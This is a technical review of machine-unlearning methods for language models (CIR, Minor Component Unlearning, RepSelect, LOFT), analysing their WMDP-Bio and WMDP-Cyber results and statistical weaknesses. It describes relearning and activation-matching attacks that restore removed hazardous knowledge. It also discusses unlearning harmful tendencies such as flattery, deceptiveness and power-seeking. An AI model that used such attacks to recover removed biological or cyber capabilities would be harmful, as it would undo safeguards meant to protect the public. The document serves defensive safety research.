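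Sondej and Yang first used a third fact, about Rome, to identify individual weights likely to cause damage, and left those weights out. In their example, the damage to the Madrid fact was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Leaving out whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%. Each row or column corresponds to one entry of the gradient or the activation, and a single entry can help represent many things, so they next removed directions instead of entries.

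### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), assumes that directions common to many forget-set texts are irrelevant to any particular fact. It removes the mean direction m from each activation, then removes the first 24 principal components from what remains:

a′ = a − (a·m)m

a_pure = a′ − (a′·v₁)v₁ − … − (a′·v₂₄)v₂₄

CIR filters the gradients the same way, using their own mean and 36 components, and builds the weight update from the filtered activation and gradient vectors. It uses the activations entering each MLP weight matrix and refits the components after every pass through the forget set.

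Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for the French fact and (10, 0, 1) for the Spanish one. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the first coordinate is the shared direction, removing it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is zero. An update built from the first vector then has no effect on the second.

Real activations do not divide so neatly, but the number of components made little difference between 12 and 48. Removing the first few activation components was crucial, and removing only the mean worked poorly.

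The loss function matters too. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, lowers the cosine similarity between the residual stream's current and original values. A model can lower it by adding a large random vector, which disrupts everything else. Sondej and Yang's MLP Breaking loss, described in the previous section, instead uses a dot product and applies it to the MLP output before it joins the residual stream.

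A search over layers shows how much the filter and the loss each contribute. On WMDP-Cyber, with unlearning in layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and no training on harmless text, accuracy after relearning was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone. Adding the CIR filter lowered it to 43.7%, and switching the loss to MLP Breaking lowered it further to 37.4%. The filter accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

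Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced accuracy, measured after relearning, 80 times as much as the best baseline did on WMDP-Bio and 30 times as much on WMDP-Cyber. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the baselines a 3% rise, because no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under the stricter limit. In an abstract for the NeurIPS conference, they gave the ratios as 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity.

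Ratios like these are unstable because the baseline's reduction is close to zero. If CIR lowers accuracy by 34 points, a ratio of 80 means the baseline lowered it by about 0.4 points. If the baseline had lowered it by 0.9 points instead, the ratio would be less than 40, even though CIR's result would be the same.

The absolute accuracies are more informative. Without training on harmless text, CIR left accuracy after relearning at 51% on WMDP-Bio and 41% on WMDP-Cyber, where guessing scores 25%. Xiao and colleagues, a separate group, later ran CIR with MLP Breaking and training on harmless text. After relearning, accuracy was 29.7% on WMDP-Bio and 37.2% on WMDP-Cyber, compared with 64.0% and 57.6% in the original model. This is a useful partial replication, though it used the same question sets and much of the same evaluation procedure. An early comment on *unlearning needs to be more selective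 progress report* describes a smaller effect, in which removing irrelevant representations from the activations lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%.

Sondej and Yang also looked for a link between disruption and relearning in 50 runs with different losses and settings. They recorded each run's accuracy when the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Relearning never raised accuracy above that level, so only the unlearning after that point was reversible. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and all 50 runs used some version of CIR on WMDP-Cyber, so the pattern may not hold in general.

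### Minor Component Unlearning

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues built on their analysis of change and recovery ratios, removes the leading components inside the loss function. Let P(h) be an activation h after removal of the mean direction and the top K − 1 centred components, and let h_o be the original activation. MLP Breaking then becomes

loss = max(0, P(h)·P(h_o) / ‖P(h_o)‖²)

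Suppose an original MLP output is (10, 1), with the leading component first. Changing it to (10, 0) lowers the ordinary loss only from 1 to 100/101. With MCU, the loss depends only on the second coordinate, so the model can lower it from 1 to 0 without changing the leading component.

Xiao and colleagues apply the other version to RMU. They take the components from the hidden states, probably the residual stream, so the RMU results do not describe MLP components.

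The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out questions after relearning, first without MCU and then with it. Years is a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6%, 53.9% | 49.8%, 48.7% | 64.3%, 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8%, 52.0% | 58.8%, 57.5% | 51.5%, 49.5% |
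| RMU and CIR | 50.5%, 43.3% | 47.6%, 39.5% | 37.4%, 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2%, 31.6% | 29.7%, 26.4% | 39.4%, 30.9% |

MCU lowered accuracy after relearning in all twelve comparisons, but its effect by itself was small except with RMU on Years. CIR had a much larger effect. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 3 to 9 points.

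The weight update for W_down is a product of the gradient at the MLP output and the hidden activations. MCU removes the leading directions from the gradient, which limits the directions in which the update can move the output. The hidden activations still contain their mean and leading components, so the update also affects harmless texts. CIR filters both the gradient and the activations. This probably explains why RMU with MCU still raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 20% on WMDP-Cyber, compared with 0.6% when CIR was added.

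Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the loss does not confine the weight update to the minor components. A change in an earlier layer can move a later MLP output in any direction, including along PC1. When they measured the shifts after unlearning, they found that MCU still moved a larger share of the change towards the minor components.

**A possible reason that CIR works.** Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of CIR based on how fast relearning acts. Let αᵢ be the variance of the relearning inputs along activation component i, and βⱼ the average squared gradient along gradient component j. They approximate the part of a weight change that remains after T relearning steps as

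exp(−ηαᵢβⱼT)

where η is the learning rate. If both α and β fall from 100 to 1 between the leading components and the ones CIR leaves in place, relearning acts 10,000 times more slowly on the latter.

This is a good reason to filter both activations and gradients, but it assumes that CIR removes the directions that matter most during relearning. That is probably true of the activation components, because the forget and relearning texts are similar. It may not be true of the gradient components, because CIR computes them from the unlearning loss, while relearning uses ordinary next-token prediction.

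### Controls on the removed directions

Removing any 32 directions from the loss might make unlearning more robust, whatever those directions represent. To test this, Xiao and colleagues removed other sets of 32 directions instead of the leading ones, using MLP Breaking with CIR on WMDP-Cyber.

| Directions removed from the loss | After unlearning | After relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
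| Mean and components 1 to 31 | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Components 33 to 64 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 17.4 |
| 32 random directions | 19.9% | 37.6% | 17.7 |

Removing directions helped only when they were the leading ones. On WMDP-Bio, accuracy after relearning was 26.4% with the eight leading directions removed, 29.3% with the next eight components removed, and 29.7% with eight random directions removed.

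The gap exaggerates the benefit on WMDP-Cyber. It fell by 11.3 points when MCU was added, but half of that drop came from higher accuracy before relearning. A score of 20% on four-choice questions is below chance, so a model can return to 25% without recovering any knowledge. Accuracy after relearning is a fairer measure, and on it the leading set beat the other two by 5 to 6 points.

The control also matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the activation they contain. Thirty-two random directions in a 4,096-entry MLP output hold an average of 0.8% of a vector's squared length, so removing them hardly changes the loss, and it is not surprising that the result was almost the same as removing nothing. A stronger control would remove enough minor components to match the variance of the leading set. If that gave no benefit, it would be much more convincing that the method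 works because of which directions it removes.

Changing the number of directions gives a more puzzling picture. At K = 2, MCU removes only the mean direction and PC1.

| K | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber, after relearning | 32.4% | 33.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| WMDP-Bio, after relearning | 36.7% | 24.3% | 26.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |

On WMDP-Cyber, removing two directions gave nearly the full benefit, so the other 30 may contribute very little. On WMDP-Bio, removing two directions was seven points worse than removing none, while removing four was five points better. Either a real difference between the datasets or variation between runs could cause this. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would distinguish the two.

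The effect of handling the mean direction separately also differs between benchmarks. On WMDP-Bio, accuracy after relearning was 26.4% with full MCU, 35.4% without special treatment of the mean, and 29.2% when the leading directions came from uncentred activations, compared with 29.7% without MCU. On WMDP-Cyber, the three versions of MCU performed about equally, at 31.6%, 31.7% and 31.1% respectively. Xiao and colleagues conclude that handling the mean separately is critical, but these accuracies support that only for WMDP-Bio.

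### Matched starting points and a different attack

Because the methods lower accuracy by different amounts before relearning begins, Xiao and colleagues also compared checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. On WMDP-Cyber, relearning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% for CIR alone and from 23.9% to 32.6% for CIR with MCU. On WMDP-Bio, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 29.6% for CIR alone and from 22.8% to 25.4% for CIR with MCU. The loss on Wikipedia text was nearly the same in each pair. These comparisons are the best evidence that adding MCU to CIR limits relearning, although the combination needed more than twice as many training steps as CIR alone to reach similar accuracy on WMDP-Cyber and 1.5 times as many on WMDP-Bio.

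They then tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on four fifths of the forget set.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber: before, after attack | WMDP-Bio: before, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2%, 58.6% | 35.1%, 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 19.1%, 35.8% | 20.5%, 31.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.8%, 28.7% | 23.9%, 28.0% |

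Xiao and colleagues describe this attack as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary relearning. On the two models that used CIR, it recovered less than ordinary relearning on WMDP-Cyber and slightly more on WMDP-Bio. It also requires the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead. The attack is more useful as a diagnostic. Matching activations on some facts restored the others almost completely after gradient ascent but not after CIR with MCU, so CIR with MCU must have changed something that the attack could not easily recover from related text.

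Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also helped in two other model families. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 41.7% to 36.4% on WMDP-Cyber, from 35.5% to 26.1% on WMDP-Bio and from 40.6% to 30.9% on Years. In Gemma2-9B, it lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 24.3% on WMDP-Cyber and from 33.3% to 28.1% on WMDP-Bio. Some of these improvements came from deeper initial forgetting. On Years, the Qwen model with MCU was already nine points lower before relearning, and both versions then regained about one point.

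Sharpness-aware training is an alternative that does not use principal components. Before each unlearning step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that relearning would take, then computes the update at the shifted weights. The aim is to find weights where a small amount of relearning has little effect.

| Added to MLP Breaking and CIR | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
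| Sharpness-aware training | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Sharpness-aware training did better on WMDP-Cyber and worse on the other two sets. With RMU and CIR, MCU did better on WMDP-Cyber (43.3% against 49.2%), while sharpness-aware training did better on WMDP-Bio (33.0% against 39.5%). However, sharpness-aware training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 57.2%, compared with 63.5% for MCU.

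When added to MLP Breaking without CIR, sharpness-aware training beat MCU on all three sets. At least one of those results is doubtful, because all five figures for this combination are identical on WMDP-Cyber and Years, which suggests a copying error. Overall, the results do not support Xiao and colleagues' claim that MCU is consistently better, though it did better in most comparisons that included CIR.

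The test sets are small, which limits how much can be concluded from these differences. The forget sets contain 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and a fifth of each is used for testing, or about 41 and 29 questions. A complete change on one biology question would move accuracy by about 3.5 points, more than the 3.3 points that MCU added to CIR on that set. MCU helped in every comparison, which is encouraging, but many of the comparisons share the same test questions.

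Some questions are also easy to guess. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP-Cyber questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore be the model guessing well again. They also note that protecting a model against biological and cyber misuse would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts.

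### Other uses of the components

The methods so far leave activations intact when the model runs. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, instead insert a projection into the model itself. Their method, LOFT, applies to the second-to-last layer of classifiers, not to the MLPs of language models. It searches for a subspace that minimizes

(share of forget-set variance kept)² + (share of remaining variance lost)²

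If a projection keeps 20% of the forget-set variance and loses 10% of the rest, the value is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Unlike CIR, LOFT chooses directions by comparing the variance of two datasets, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that high variance on the forget set means irrelevance. LOFT leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone with access to them could remove the projection and recover the original classifier.

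Fang and colleagues also compared the original classifier with one retrained from scratch without the forget data. In the retrained classifier, the forget data's features were concentrated in fewer leading components, apparently because it had never learned directions for telling those examples apart. The effect was clearest when a whole class was missing and weaker for individual examples.

RepSelect, the 2026 successor to CIR by Sondej and colleagues, reduces the leading components by different amounts instead of deleting them. It adds up the weight gradient over the whole forget set, applies an SVD, and multiplies the part along singular vector i by

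s_min / sᵢ

where s_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values used. RepSelect does this on both the input and output sides of the matrix. If the singular values are 100, 10 and 1, the first pass makes them all 1, and the second makes them 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The direction that dominated the original update now has the least influence.

Sondej and colleagues then tested the idea more directly by confining unlearning to one band of gradient components at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting, and relearning recovered less. This is better evidence than comparing complete methods, because only the band changes. However, the bands come from the SVD of the weight gradient, and its top 50 directions overlap by 65% with the top 50 components of the activations.

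On WMDP-Bio in Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the correct answer after relearning was 3.8% with RepSelect and 14.8% with NPO, compared with 16.8% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. RepSelect reduced the probability by 13 points and NPO by 2. Across three models and five datasets, Sondej and colleagues report reductions 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's. In an ICML abstract about an earlier version tested on four models, they reported 4 to 50 times.

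An attacker might try to relearn in the same low-variance directions. Sondej and colleagues simulated this by removing the top 512 directions from the attacker's gradient. The answer probability rose only to 2.7%, less than with ordinary relearning. Adding sharpness-aware training to NPO did not help in their setup: the answer probability was 15.6%, slightly worse than with NPO alone.

The text samples from Sondej and colleagues are less convincing evidence about what the components mean. Sondej and colleagues describe the leading components as broad topics and the minor ones as specific details of the forget set. But in Qwen3-8B, the texts with the largest projections on the 400th component include a general fact, that *Bordetella pertussis*, which causes whooping cough, is a bacterium. The texts for the second component include a specific detail, the function of a particular viral protein.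 Both examples contradict the description, and each list contains only three texts.

### Knowledge and tendencies

CIR relies on the relevant directions being rare. Sondej and Yang argue that this assumption is reasonable for knowledge, because each fact appears in only a few texts. They warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, because a harmful tendency can be present throughout the forget set. PCA would then rank the tendency's direction among the leading components, and CIR would protect the tendency instead of removing it.

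Sondej and colleagues provided a first test of this by applying RepSelect to two tendencies: giving harmful answers to questions about animal abuse, and flattering users or endorsing their views. Models often suppress such behaviour by default, so the method first trains a small temporary adapter on the harmful examples to bring it out, then computes the unlearning update. Leaving out the adapter reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on the tendency datasets and on a dataset of facts about famous people, but made little difference on WMDP.

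RepSelect beat the baselines on both tendencies, but its effect on animal abuse was small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the per-token probability of held-out harmful responses was 15.6% in the original model. Unlearning lowered it to 12.8%, but the relearning attack raised it to 17.8%, above its original level. This was about 13% lower than in an original model given the same attack, a much smaller reduction than the 77% on WMDP-Bio.

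Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions in token probability compound. If each token keeps 87% of its original probability, one specific 50-token response becomes about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). The chance of the model giving some harmful answer may fall much less, because it can express the same advice in a huge number of ways. Sampling answers and rating them would measure that chance more directly.

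The band experiment also partly supports the warning. For animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B, unlearning in the higher-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed more of it. The common directions seem to carry part of this tendency, even though changes to them do not last.

A later change to RepSelect may reduce the problem. Sondej and colleagues now recommend computing the SVD on harmless text and dividing by the squared singular values. With this stronger damping, harmless text was a better source of components than the forget set for both tendencies and for facts about famous people, in all three models. On the WMDP sets, results from the two sources differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. The advantage of harmless text would be expected if the forget set's leading components include the harmful tendency, since components from harmless text would be less likely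 to protect it.

The models in these experiments are fairly small. Most have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the largest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has 15.7 billion but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. Animal abuse and flattery are also easy to illustrate with matched pairs of good and bad answers. Deceptiveness is harder because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another, so a researcher may struggle to collect texts whose components isolate it.
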